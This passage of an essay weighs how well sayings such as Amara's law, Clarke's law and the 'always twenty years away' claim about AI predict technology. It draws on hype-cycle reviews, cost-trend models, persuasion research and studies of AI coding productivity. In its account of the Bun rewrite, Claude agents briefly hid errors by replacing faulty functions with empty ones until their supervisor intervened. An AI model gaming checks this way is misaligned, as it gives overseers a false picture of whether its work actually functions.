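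These mechanisms are plausible, and they are a good reason to find out how common the pattern is. But friction can also make a technology fail, and the examples in the *Digitopoly* column all survived it. The column also argues that nobody in 1995 could have foreseen the commercial internet of 2025, because no one person had the relevant knowledge. That is a reason to expect large errors in long-range forecasts, but not a reason to expect the forecasts to be too low.

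### How to test it

To test Amara's law, a researcher would have to settle everything that the wording leaves open before looking at any results:

1. Choose the technologies while they are new, by a rule that ignores how they turn out. Every entry in some annual list of emerging technologies would do.
2. Decide whose forecasts count, and collect all of them that give a number and a date.
3. Fix the two horizons. Gates's two years and ten years are as good as any.
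4. Pick a measure of effect, such as the share of firms that use the technology, and compare the forecast with the outcome at each horizon.
5. Score a technology that disappears as zero, and keep it in the sample.

Each technology then falls into one of four groups, because the forecast can be too high or too low at two years and at ten. Amara's law is the claim that forecasts are usually too high at two years and too low at ten. If a coin toss decided each error, about a quarter of the technologies would fit that pattern, so the share that fits must be clearly above 25% to support the law.

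The fifth rule probably matters most. Suppose the researcher follows 100 technologies. Sixty fizzle out, so the forecasts were too high at both horizons. Fifteen spread faster than anyone expected, so the forecasts were too low at both. The other 25 start slowly and then overtake the forecasts, just as Amara's law requires. The law therefore holds for 25 of the 100, no better than the coin. But people seldom reminisce about the 60 failures. Among the 40 technologies that are still around, the law holds for 25, or five in eight, and anyone who thinks back over the technologies they actually use will find it a pretty good rule. (All these numbers are invented.)

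Amara could still be right in this example if one of the 100 technologies turned into something like the internet. The total effect of all 100 might then exceed the sum of the forecasts, even though most of the individual forecasts were too high. An investor who owns a share of all 100 would care about that total, but someone who wants to know about one particular technology should care about how many of the forecasts were too high.

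### What the hype cycle data show

The closest thing to this study uses the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. Its curve rises from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rises more gently to a "plateau of productivity". This is roughly Amara's law, if the law is read as saying that early hope gives way to excessive gloom. Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve before anyone knows how they will turn out, which removes much of the selection effect.

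In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviews the old hype cycle charts because he could find no useful review of them. The technologies on the 1995 chart alone had a wide mix of outcomes. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, is now so common that people hardly notice it. "Emergent computing" has vanished from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost ready but took decades longer.

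*The Economist* extended Mullany's work for its 2024 column and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Cloud computing rose without a bust, while home 3D printers had a bust and had not recovered. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not rise again. If "rising again" means reaching widespread use, these two figures imply that about 50 of every 100 technologies fall into the trough and 20 of those recover, while the other 50 do not follow the curve.

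An academic review supports the same conclusion, although its summary is much vaguer. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found "incongruences" with the firm's reports. They suggest researchers might keep the idea of peaks and disappointments without the model itself.

This evidence is not very solid, because a technology's position on the curve is an analyst's opinion of other people's opinions. In the *Economist* column, the innovation scholar Ethan Mollick reasonably calls the underlying material "vibe-based data". Mullany also found that Gartner's charts had failed to identify most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 while they were at an early stage. And these reviews can't show whether people's forecasts were too high or too low, because a position on the curve is not a numerical forecast.

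On *The Economist*'s figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering. That is a useful base rate, but it is too low to justify the way people most often use Amara's law, which is to reassure one another that disappointment is what always happens just before a technology succeeds. The column applied the base rate to AI, which had fallen out of favour with investors in the summer of 2024, and concluded that there was no guarantee of success. AI did not fade away after that. Things with a 40% chance happen quite often, so this doesn't discredit the base rate, but it is a reminder that a base rate drawn from such a mixed collection of technologies can only be a starting point.

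### Clarke's first law

Clarke's law about elderly scientists who call things impossible is as loosely worded as Amara's and has an extra flaw. In the full version, from a 1962 essay, such a scientist is also almost certainly right when he calls something possible. Clarke did define "elderly", though, which in physics meant over thirty. That definition covers both the 62-year-old Rutherford and Leo Szilard, who was 35 when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

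Another flaw in Clarke's law is that neither half has a deadline. Building a machine proves that it is possible, but no number of years without the machine proves that it is impossible. Events can therefore settle only the cases in which the machine gets built, and in those cases every scientist who called it possible was right and every scientist who called it impossible was wrong. If we look only at settled cases, Clarke's law would seem to have a perfect record even if scientists had answered at random.

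Physicists over thirty have also rejected perpetual motion machines for generations, and nobody thinks that they are very probably wrong.

To test the law, you would give every statement a deadline of, say, thirty years, collect the statements by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they proved right, and compare scientists above Clarke's age limit with those below it. The comparison is necessary because if younger scientists were wrong just as often, the word "elderly" would add nothing to the law's predictions.

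### Two sayings about AI that researchers tested

Some sayings are specific enough to check. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested two common beliefs about when people expect human-level AI. They used 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered in a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

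Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which the predictor saw a 50% chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. He used his judgement to date phrases such as "during this century". If someone had given a date only for a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

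One of the beliefs was the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict a longed-for technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in 1993 that colleagues who expected people to upload their minds into computers tended to predict it would happen around the time they themselves turned seventy. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine turned this observation into a law in 2007 and named it after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

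Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. If the law were true, the predicted dates would cluster around the year each predictor could expect to die. Only 12 of the 55, or 22%, fell within five years of it on either side. That is little more than the roughly 17% expected by chance if the dates were spread evenly across the sixty years around the expected death.

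The test doesn't show that Maes was wrong about her colleagues, because Kelly's law covers favourable predictions and the 55 were not limited to people who hoped that AI would rescue them. But the law fails as a reason to dismiss AI forecasts in general, which is how people tend to use it.

The other belief was that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala describe the cynical explanation that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant and that nobody can prove it wrong during the researcher's current career. They found that 21 of the 62 predictions from "experts" (34%) lay 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from everyone else (39%).

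Nearly two-thirds of the 95 predictions fell outside this range, so "always" is wrong. But the range was unusually popular, and Armstrong and Sotala reasonably call the result weak evidence for the saying.

Even if everyone did say "twenty years", and kept saying it for decades, this wouldn't prove that they were guessing. Like the player with her 20-sided die, a good forecaster can keep moving the date back, just as a bad one can, although one hopes researchers learn something as they go along.

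Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had placed human-level AI about as many years ahead as the other predictions did, which they take as a sign that newer predictions may suffer from the same biases. That inference seems too quick, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due was necessarily wrong and there were no correct ones for comparison. Two people can also both say "twenty years" based on very different knowledge.

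### The misread column

The paper's best-known claim, that experts' predictions about AI are indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. It appears in the abstract and is the sort of finding that people remember and repeat.

Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, explained the error in 2016 on the blog of her research group, AI Impacts. The public dataset had no column that separated experts from non-experts. Eight columns recorded the method behind each prediction, such as a causal model or a philosophical argument, and one of these methods was "expert authority". In the dataset, 62 predictions had that label and 33 did not, matching the sizes of the two groups in the paper. Kaj Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong had mistaken this column for a list of experts, and both accepted that the finding rested on an error.

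The label seems to have covered experts who trusted their own intuition and non-experts who trusted an expert. An AI researcher who gave an argument would therefore count as a non-expert. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on AI, counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because the dataset held several of their predictions. Grace notes that this overlap makes the agreement between experts and non-experts less surprising.

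Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty or so were doubtful for other reasons. So the labels were too unreliable to support the claim, though they were not random.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data again, using what the predictors actually did:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
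|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on AGI were about twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, and four times as likely as the "others". Armstrong warns that the data are "incredibly sparse", and a few predictions either way could change these percentages a lot. The table also doesn't show which group was right, and AGI researchers, like Anthropic's staff, may have chosen their work because they were already optimistic.

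Most of the paper's findings don't depend on the bad column. The test of the Maes–Garreau law never used it. If we ignore the two groups, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) still cluster at 16 to 25 years. The predictions also still disagree enormously, with gaps of fifty years common, which is a good reason to distrust any single predictor's date. But the dataset doesn't show that an AI researcher's date is worth no more than a journalist's, though that may be true.

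Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data and had made a claim precise enough to be wrong.

### Moore's law and other technology trends

In 1965, the same year that Licklider repeated his maxim, the engineer Gordon Moore wrote that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue for ten years and predicted about 65,000 components per chip in 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to one doubling every two years.

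Saffo compares Amara with Moore because neither man named his own law and both regarded it as more of an observation. But counting components can show which version of Moore's law is right. Over ten years, the number of components grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year and 32-fold if it doubles every two years. No similar count could decide between Ridley's version of Amara's law and Gates's.

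Because Moore named a quantity and a rate, other researchers could also test whether the same kind of rule works elsewhere. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed rules on the costs of 62 technologies. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to the data available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. Those from a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, were nearly as accurate. The two laws are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially.

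Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year it moves by a steady trend plus a random shock. In the simplest version, where one year's shock tells you nothing about the next, the expected squared error of a forecast is

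K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead you are forecasting, and m is how many years of past data you have. The τ is there because shocks pile up over time. The τ²/m is there because you have to estimate the trend from limited data, and a small error in the slope grows with every year that you extend the line.

Suppose the typical shock is 10% and you have twenty years of data. The true cost five years ahead then has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of your forecast. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the factor is about 1.9. Farmer and Lafond's full model gives wider ranges because it lets part of each shock carry over into the next year. When they checked the model by hindcasting on 53 technologies, the errors fitted the predicted pattern well.

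Amara's law gives the direction of forecasting errors but not their size. For most purposes the size is more useful, because it tells you how far to spread your probabilities, and a trend forecast of this kind provides it, though without a direction. Such a forecast would also make a good baseline for the study of Amara's law described above. If people forecast too high in the short run and too low in the long run, a simple extrapolation without that bias should be more accurate than their forecasts at both horizons.

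These results have their own selection effect. A technology that disappeared after three years leaves no long record of costs, so the datasets consist mostly of technologies that lasted. Anyone who applies the error formula to a new invention assumes it will last too.

Trends can also break. Armstrong and Sotala suggest looking for weak points by imagining that history had gone a little differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law did well on this check because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. Armstrong and Sotala left open whether it would keep carrying over to new kinds of chip.

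The larger limit is that these rules forecast costs and components, while most arguments about transformative technology concern what people will be able to do with them. Armstrong and Sotala found a group of AI predictions that relied on Moore's law alone. The predictor estimates how many operations per second a human brain performs, extends the trend until computers match it, and predicts AI for that year. This method can give a reasonable date for the hardware, but it gives a date for AI only if faster hardware and steady work are enough without new ideas, and many of the predictors never argued that they are.

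## Why memorable sayings and stories persuade

People repeated Amara's law for decades before anyone compared it with data, presumably because it sounded right. Psychologists have found that some of the things that make a sentence sound right are unrelated to whether it is true.

### Sayings with equally good opposites

Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do, observed in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946) that proverbs almost always come in contradictory pairs, such as "Look before you leap" and "He who hesitates is lost". This makes them ideal for justifying a decision already made, because one of the two will always fit. But Simon argued that they "prove too much" to be useful as a theory, just as Newton would have added little to science by announcing only that particles of matter either attract or repel each other.

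Simon found the same fault in the management principles of his day. One principle was that a manager should supervise only a few people. Another was that a matter should pass through as few levels as possible before someone acts on it. He set out opposite recommendations for a small health department, one based on each principle. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overworked, so the remedy is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the second, those two posts already exist and cause delays, so the remedy is to abolish them.

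Both recommendations sound sensible, and both principles identify a real problem. But neither principle shows how large the problem is, so a manager can't use them to decide how many people should report to her. Supporters of narrow supervision had suggested three, five and even eleven, without explaining how they chose the number.

Sayings about technology have the same problem. "New technology always takes longer than its makers say" has a familiar opposite, "The future always arrives sooner than you think". Suppose a company announces that it will sell a robot that can do any household chore by 2035. Someone who expects a delay will quote the first saying and mention the long wait for speech recognition. Someone who expects the robot early will quote the second and mention how badly Wilbur Wright misjudged flight. Each of them chose a saying that fitted what they already thought about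 robots. Their opinions may be worth something if they know the field, but the saying adds nothing to "I think it will be late". (Amara's law avoids having an opposite by putting both halves of the pair into one sentence.)

Each saying sounds true on its own, so people can easily miss that another contradicts it. In 1986 the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen reported that people rated both proverbs and their opposites as true. Both ratings can be reasonable, since caution saves some people and hesitation ruins others. But when a proverb and its opposite both sound true, that impression can't help you choose between them.

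### Rhyme

Rhyme helps make a saying seem true. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that a pilot group of students didn't recognise, such as "Woes unite foes". They wrote two non-rhyming versions of each with the same meaning, such as "Woes unite enemies". Sixty other students each read ten originals and twenty altered versions, and rated from 1 to 9 how accurately each described human behaviour.

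The rhyming originals averaged 6.38, and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. The students found all the versions about equally easy to understand. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether rhyming aphorisms are more accurate than others, all 60 said no.

The altered versions might just be worse sentences. "Great spenders are bad loaners", for example, is clumsy even apart from the lost rhyme. In a second study, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), McGlone and Tofighbakhsh addressed this by adding aphorisms that had never rhymed. They changed "Fools live poor to die rich", for instance, to "Fools live poor to die wealthy". Changing a word in these aphorisms made no difference to the ratings, while changing one in a rhyming aphorism lowered them again. The advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate what a saying meant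 from how poetic it was. Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they are seen as more sincere*, a commercial summary, gives the sample as 100 people.

A replication in Croatian found a much smaller effect. Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla*, showed 50 little-known proverbs, 23 of which rhymed, to 153 people aged 18 to 25. Under the standard instructions, the rhyming proverbs scored 5.28 out of 7 in their original form and 5.04 without the rhyme, while the non-rhyming proverbs scored 4.96 in both forms. Removing a proverb's rhyme lowered its rating by about 4% of the length of the scale, compared with 13 to 15% in the first American study. Rhyme, when statistically separated from other differences between the proverbs, explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

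Half of the Croatian participants also read a sentence asking them to consider only the meaning. In that group, the rhyme raised ratings by 0.09 points instead of 0.24, but chance could easily explain the difference, so the study doesn't confirm that a warning helps. It doesn't refute it either, because the Croatians saw only one extra line on a screen, while an experimenter read the American students a longer explanation.

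Few sayings about technology rhyme, but other patterns in their wording may make them more persuasive. Tonković and Marković describe a 2022 study of sentences whose second half repeats words from the first in reverse order, like the one about looking into the abyss until the abyss looks into you. People judged these sentences more accurate than versions in which a synonym broke the pattern. Amara's law may also seem somewhat more accurate because of its parallel phrases about the short run and the long run.

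### Repetition

People who follow technology hear the same sayings again and again. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people first read a list of statements that they are unlikely to know the truth of, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes some of those statements with new ones.

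In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, so they corrected for this and estimated an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

Suppose that 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones feel true to you when you first read them. As evidence that a statement is true, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. If your ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 standard deviations raises those shares to about 73% and 55%, which lowers the ratio to about 1.3.

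The calculation assumes that repetition helps true and false statements equally. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

This is why made-up quotations, such as Charles Duell's supposed line about inventions, can come to feel like common knowledge. Rewording them doesn't seem to prevent this. In 16 results where people saw the same idea in different words, the effect was at least as large as with exact repetition.

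The effect of repetition depends more on what people do when they first encounter a statement. The later effect was 0.47 if they simply read or heard it, but only 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, if they had to judge whether it was true. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for advertising claims, which people have good reason to distrust.

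The protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some of the statements might be false made no clear difference in the pooled studies. Telling people that specific statements were false worked better, and on average they then rated the repeated statements as less true than new ones. So learning that a particular quotation is fake gives a reader some defence against believing it when they hear it again, but knowing only that many quotations are fake may help very little.

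### Stories against statistics

When an anecdote conflicts with a statistic based on many cases, people should usually give the statistic more weight. In *Involved but Inaccurate*, Freling, Saini and Yang (2014) tested whether they do. They asked 293 paid online participants to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer satisfaction ratings, but a colleague's experience favoured the other.

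Suppose 400 of 500 customers were satisfied with the first policy and the colleague was not. Adding her to the sample lowers the satisfaction rate from 80% to 79.8%, which is too small a drop to justify switching.

People followed the ratings more closely when the researchers made the choice more important without making participants feel more at risk. But when the choice mattered more because something was more likely to go wrong, people relied more on the colleague's story. The researchers suggest that danger makes a decision feel vivid and emotional, and that people then prefer evidence that is also vivid and emotional.

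A later review of 61 papers, *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found a similar split. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, or because the issue concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue didn't concern health or it affected other people.

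If this carries over to technology, someone forecasting when robots will pick most of the world's strawberries will probably prefer figures on costs and sales. When the same person forecasts whether AI will take her own job within five years, she may give more weight to a friend's recent job loss. The second forecast matters far more to her, so ignoring the figures would be a more serious mistake there.

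A forecaster may also forget statistics sooner than stories. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023), in *Stories, statistics, and memory*, report that stories come to mind more easily than statistics do. Someone who weighed both properly in March could therefore make a forecast in June remembering only the story. A sincere story can also be wrong even about the one case it describes, as when software developers misjudge how much faster AI tools make them.

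### Sayings as stored experience

A good defense of old sayings is that they have had many chances to fail over the generations, so perhaps they lasted because they work. Tonković and Marković cite earlier researchers who held that a proverb must be useful to survive, and add that someone who quotes one draws on their ancestors' experience. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* suggests that people in experiments may reason the same way, trusting a familiar saying because they assume it became familiar for a reason.

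That explanation can't account for the rhyme results, because the aphorisms were new to the participants. It can't easily account for the repetition results either, because the experimenter did the repeating in those studies. But it could still be right about some sayings outside the laboratory.

Trusting a saying because it has lasted works best where people could have dropped it if it had failed. A carpenter who ignores "Measure twice, cut once" may discover the mistake the same afternoon, and has to pay for the wood. Carpenters make so many cuts that they would probably have noticed if the second measurement were a waste of time. Programmers have a similar rule, "Never deploy on a Friday". Teams release software often, faults tend to show up within hours, and the people who repeat the rule are the ones who would have to fix those faults over the weekend.

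Suppose that good advice of this kind has a 90% chance of surviving in a trade, and bad advice has a 30% chance because people notice that it fails. A saying's survival then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its being good advice. If you initially thought it was equally likely to be good or bad, you should now be 75% confident that it is good.

A saying's survival can show that its rule is worth following, but not how often the thing it warns about happens. Programmers would still keep the rule against releasing software on Fridays if nineteen out of twenty Friday releases went well, because of the one that failed. The rule is therefore not evidence that this Friday's release will probably fail.

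A saying's survival is much weaker evidence of its truth when the saying is about transformative technology, because cases are few and take a long time to play out, and someone who quotes the wrong saying at a conference rarely faces consequences. If the saying also gives no dates, nobody can show that it failed. A false saying would then survive about as often as a true one, so the likelihood ratio for survival would be about 1.

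The same saying can be well supported in one setting and not in another. An engineer who says that new technology takes longer than its makers claim may have watched fifty product launches, most of them late. Those launches are a decent reason to expect the next one to be late, but they are very weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody has seen that happen.

If people can't check whether a saying works, they have to keep or drop it for other reasons. Tracy, Patterson and Halpert (2003), in *Evaluating Proverbs by Predicting their Truth*, cite Teigen's finding that people prefer to keep proverbs they rate as truer. Since rhyme and repetition raise those ratings, a false saying that rhymes or is often repeated can last as well as a true one. "Opposites attract" and "Birds of a feather flock together" have both lasted, and McGlone and Tofighbakhsh note that the first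 has kept its reputation despite research on attraction that contradicts it.

A saying can still prompt a useful question, even if its survival shows nothing. Gamble, Turner-Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Putting proverbs to the test*, use proverbs to teach students how to test hypotheses, and a forecaster can use sayings in a similar way. For the household robot, "New technology always takes longer than its makers say" could prompt her to look up how late the company's earlier products were. "The future always arrives sooner than you think" could prompt her to check whether robots have recently passed any tests earlier than forecasters expected. It helps that the sayings contradict each other, because together they lead her to look for evidence on both sides. If she finds that the company's last five products were two years late on average, she has a reason to move her forecast from 2035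 towards 2037, and her argument doesn't need the saying.

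## What first-hand experience can and cannot show

Someone who has used a new technology every day for months may know things about it that no statistics cover yet. People use this kind of experience to support three kinds of claim: that something can happen, how often it happens, and how large an effect is or what caused it. A single account can establish the first, but not the second or third. The case of the programmer whose AI system did a week's work in an afternoon can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. If your neighbour drives 400 miles on one charge of her electric car, you can't tell how much of the distance came from the battery and how much from a tailwind.

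### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and wrote it in the programming language Zig. By 2026, its code had grown to 535,496 lines. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all of it into another language, Rust, in 11 days that May.

Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. Sumner read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong, such as when the copies were getting rid of error messages by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. By the end, the new version passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes over a million checks, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

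Willison (2026), an outsider, confirmed part of this by searching the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer. He found the names of 563 Rust source files, including Bun's, so the translated program was already running on many people's machines.

This one case is enough to show that AI agents can translate a program of this size in under two weeks with one engineer supervising, so anyone who forecast that this would be impossible before 2030 was wrong.

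We know much less about how often such a project would succeed. Bun's tests were in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old version and the new one. The job was a line-by-line translation with no new design. Sumner, who supervised it, had written the original and had a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He says he didn't expect the project to work when he set aside a week to try it. If it had failed, he might well have gone back to fixing bugs without writing a report, and we can't tell how many other people tried something similar, failed and didn't report it.

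Sumner also thinks that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job by hand, which is about 100 times the 11 days of one engineer's work that he reports. The 11 days are on record, but the three engineer-years are his guess about a project that never took place. The 11 days also end when he merged the new code into the main version. By 8 July, when he published his report, his team had fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced, and the official release was still to come. Counting up to that date lowers the factor to about 17, although a translation by hand would have needed some fixing afterwards too.

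Sumner adds that they would never have done it by hand, and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one at a time. So the agents didn't save three engineer-years of work. The research organisation METR tried to allow for this when it surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. People with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have left alone, so METR (2026) asked how much more *value* the workers created with AI, as distinct from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it.

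### The same kind of tool in many hands

If Sumner's experience were typical, software companies should be producing many times more than they used to. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, packages of code changes that a developer submits for review. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

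That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company over the same months. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two other methods, which compared each new user only with people who hadn't yet started, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, and either could plausibly be due to chance. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

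Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the most eager may have changed their working habits at the same time. The setting was favourable too, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. The researchers recommend treating their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

The average also hides a difference between newer and older code repositories. When developers took up AI, output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Two people at the same company could therefore give accurate but opposite accounts of the same tool.

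The number of pull requests also doesn't show how much useful software developers produced. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to release, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. With all generations of AI tools combined, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the big app stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

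Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes an MIT economist who hears that developers do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". Such reports can be true even if releases rise by only 30%. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, 40 of them spent writing code, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. The release now takes 64 hours, so the team can ship about 56% more. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could ship only 67% more, because the other 60 hours would remain. Demirer and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that people still have to review, test and release what the AI writes.

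The programmer in this example is right that she writes code ten times faster, but using that figure to forecast the industry's software output would be a mistake.

### A trial in which developers misjudged their own speed

A programmer can also be wrong about her own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR with 16 experienced developers. On average, they had worked for five years on the project they used in the trial. These were large public projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

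Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

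| | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been small. But the developers believed they had saved a fifth of their time, which is well outside that interval.

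Developers in the trial could be so wrong about the time AI saved them because they had to imagine how long each task would have taken without it. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, a developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe it would have taken about 149 minutes without it. In the trial, comparable tasks without AI took about 100 minutes. She can time the work she did with AI, but she can't check her estimate of 149 minutes, because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions.

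The coin toss replaces the imagined time without AI with a measured one. If developers had chosen when to use AI, they might have saved it for easy tasks, which would have made it look fast even if it did nothing. The toss doesn't depend on a task's difficulty, so on average the tasks done without AI show how long the others would have taken without it. Because the coin is tossed for every task rather than once per developer, each person works both ways, so a few unusually quick people can't distort the comparison.

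Random assignment doesn't balance the two groups perfectly. The tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions, and took 34% longer on average before any adjustment. The researchers could correct this to 19% only because they had collected the predictions before each coin toss.

The trial's main measure was itself a first-hand report, the time developers said they had spent on each task. Other measures gave similar results. The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. So they could report reasonably well how long their work took, but they were poor judges of how long it would have taken otherwise.

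Domenic, who maintains the jsdom project and took part in the trial, gives one reason why slow work can feel fast. He found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. One such task, writing a large batch of tests, took 4 hours and 20 minutes when he had expected one hour. But he also fixed a bug without AI in 6 minutes when he had expected 20, and he declines to draw conclusions from single tasks. His estimates were so far off in both directions that his 19 tasks could not have shown much by themselves.

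Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add, and the researchers say that small new projects might see a large speed-up. The AI tools they used are also long out of date. The size of the developers' misjudgement generalizes better. They were skilled and had just spent weeks on the work, yet they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, an error of 39 percentage points.

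### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a larger study in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that using AI changed the time tasks took by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both groups appear to have been faster with AI, but both intervals include zero.

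The plus and minus signs are easy to get wrong. METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", which a literal reader could take for a slowdown. Domenic's account of the first trial uses minus signs for the slowdown's interval, while METR's own page uses plus signs. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains of a different mistake in posts that announced an "18% productivity boost" as if the study had established one.

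Many developers refused to take part in METR's study because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Of the participants, 30 to 50% told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the study because they might have to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. A study that randomly assigns only the tasks people are willing to do without AI leaves out the ones where they expect AI to help most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, and it is hard to measure how long one task took when someone worked on another while waiting.

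METR concludes, partly from conversations with the participants, that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. METR had just shown how unreliable developers' impressions are, and it repeats that warning in the same update. But some of what the participants reported was about their own choices. A developer is in a good position to know, for example, that she left out a task because she didn't want to do it by hand.

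The developers may have been wrong to expect AI to save time on those tasks, since the same sort of expectation failed in the first trial. TFD (2026) makes a rough check using METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced the time by about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted savings of at least an hour, and by about 5% on the rest, so their expectations may have contained some information this time. But TFD doesn't work out how uncertain the figures are, and a 12% saving is much smaller than a cut from 20 hours to 2.

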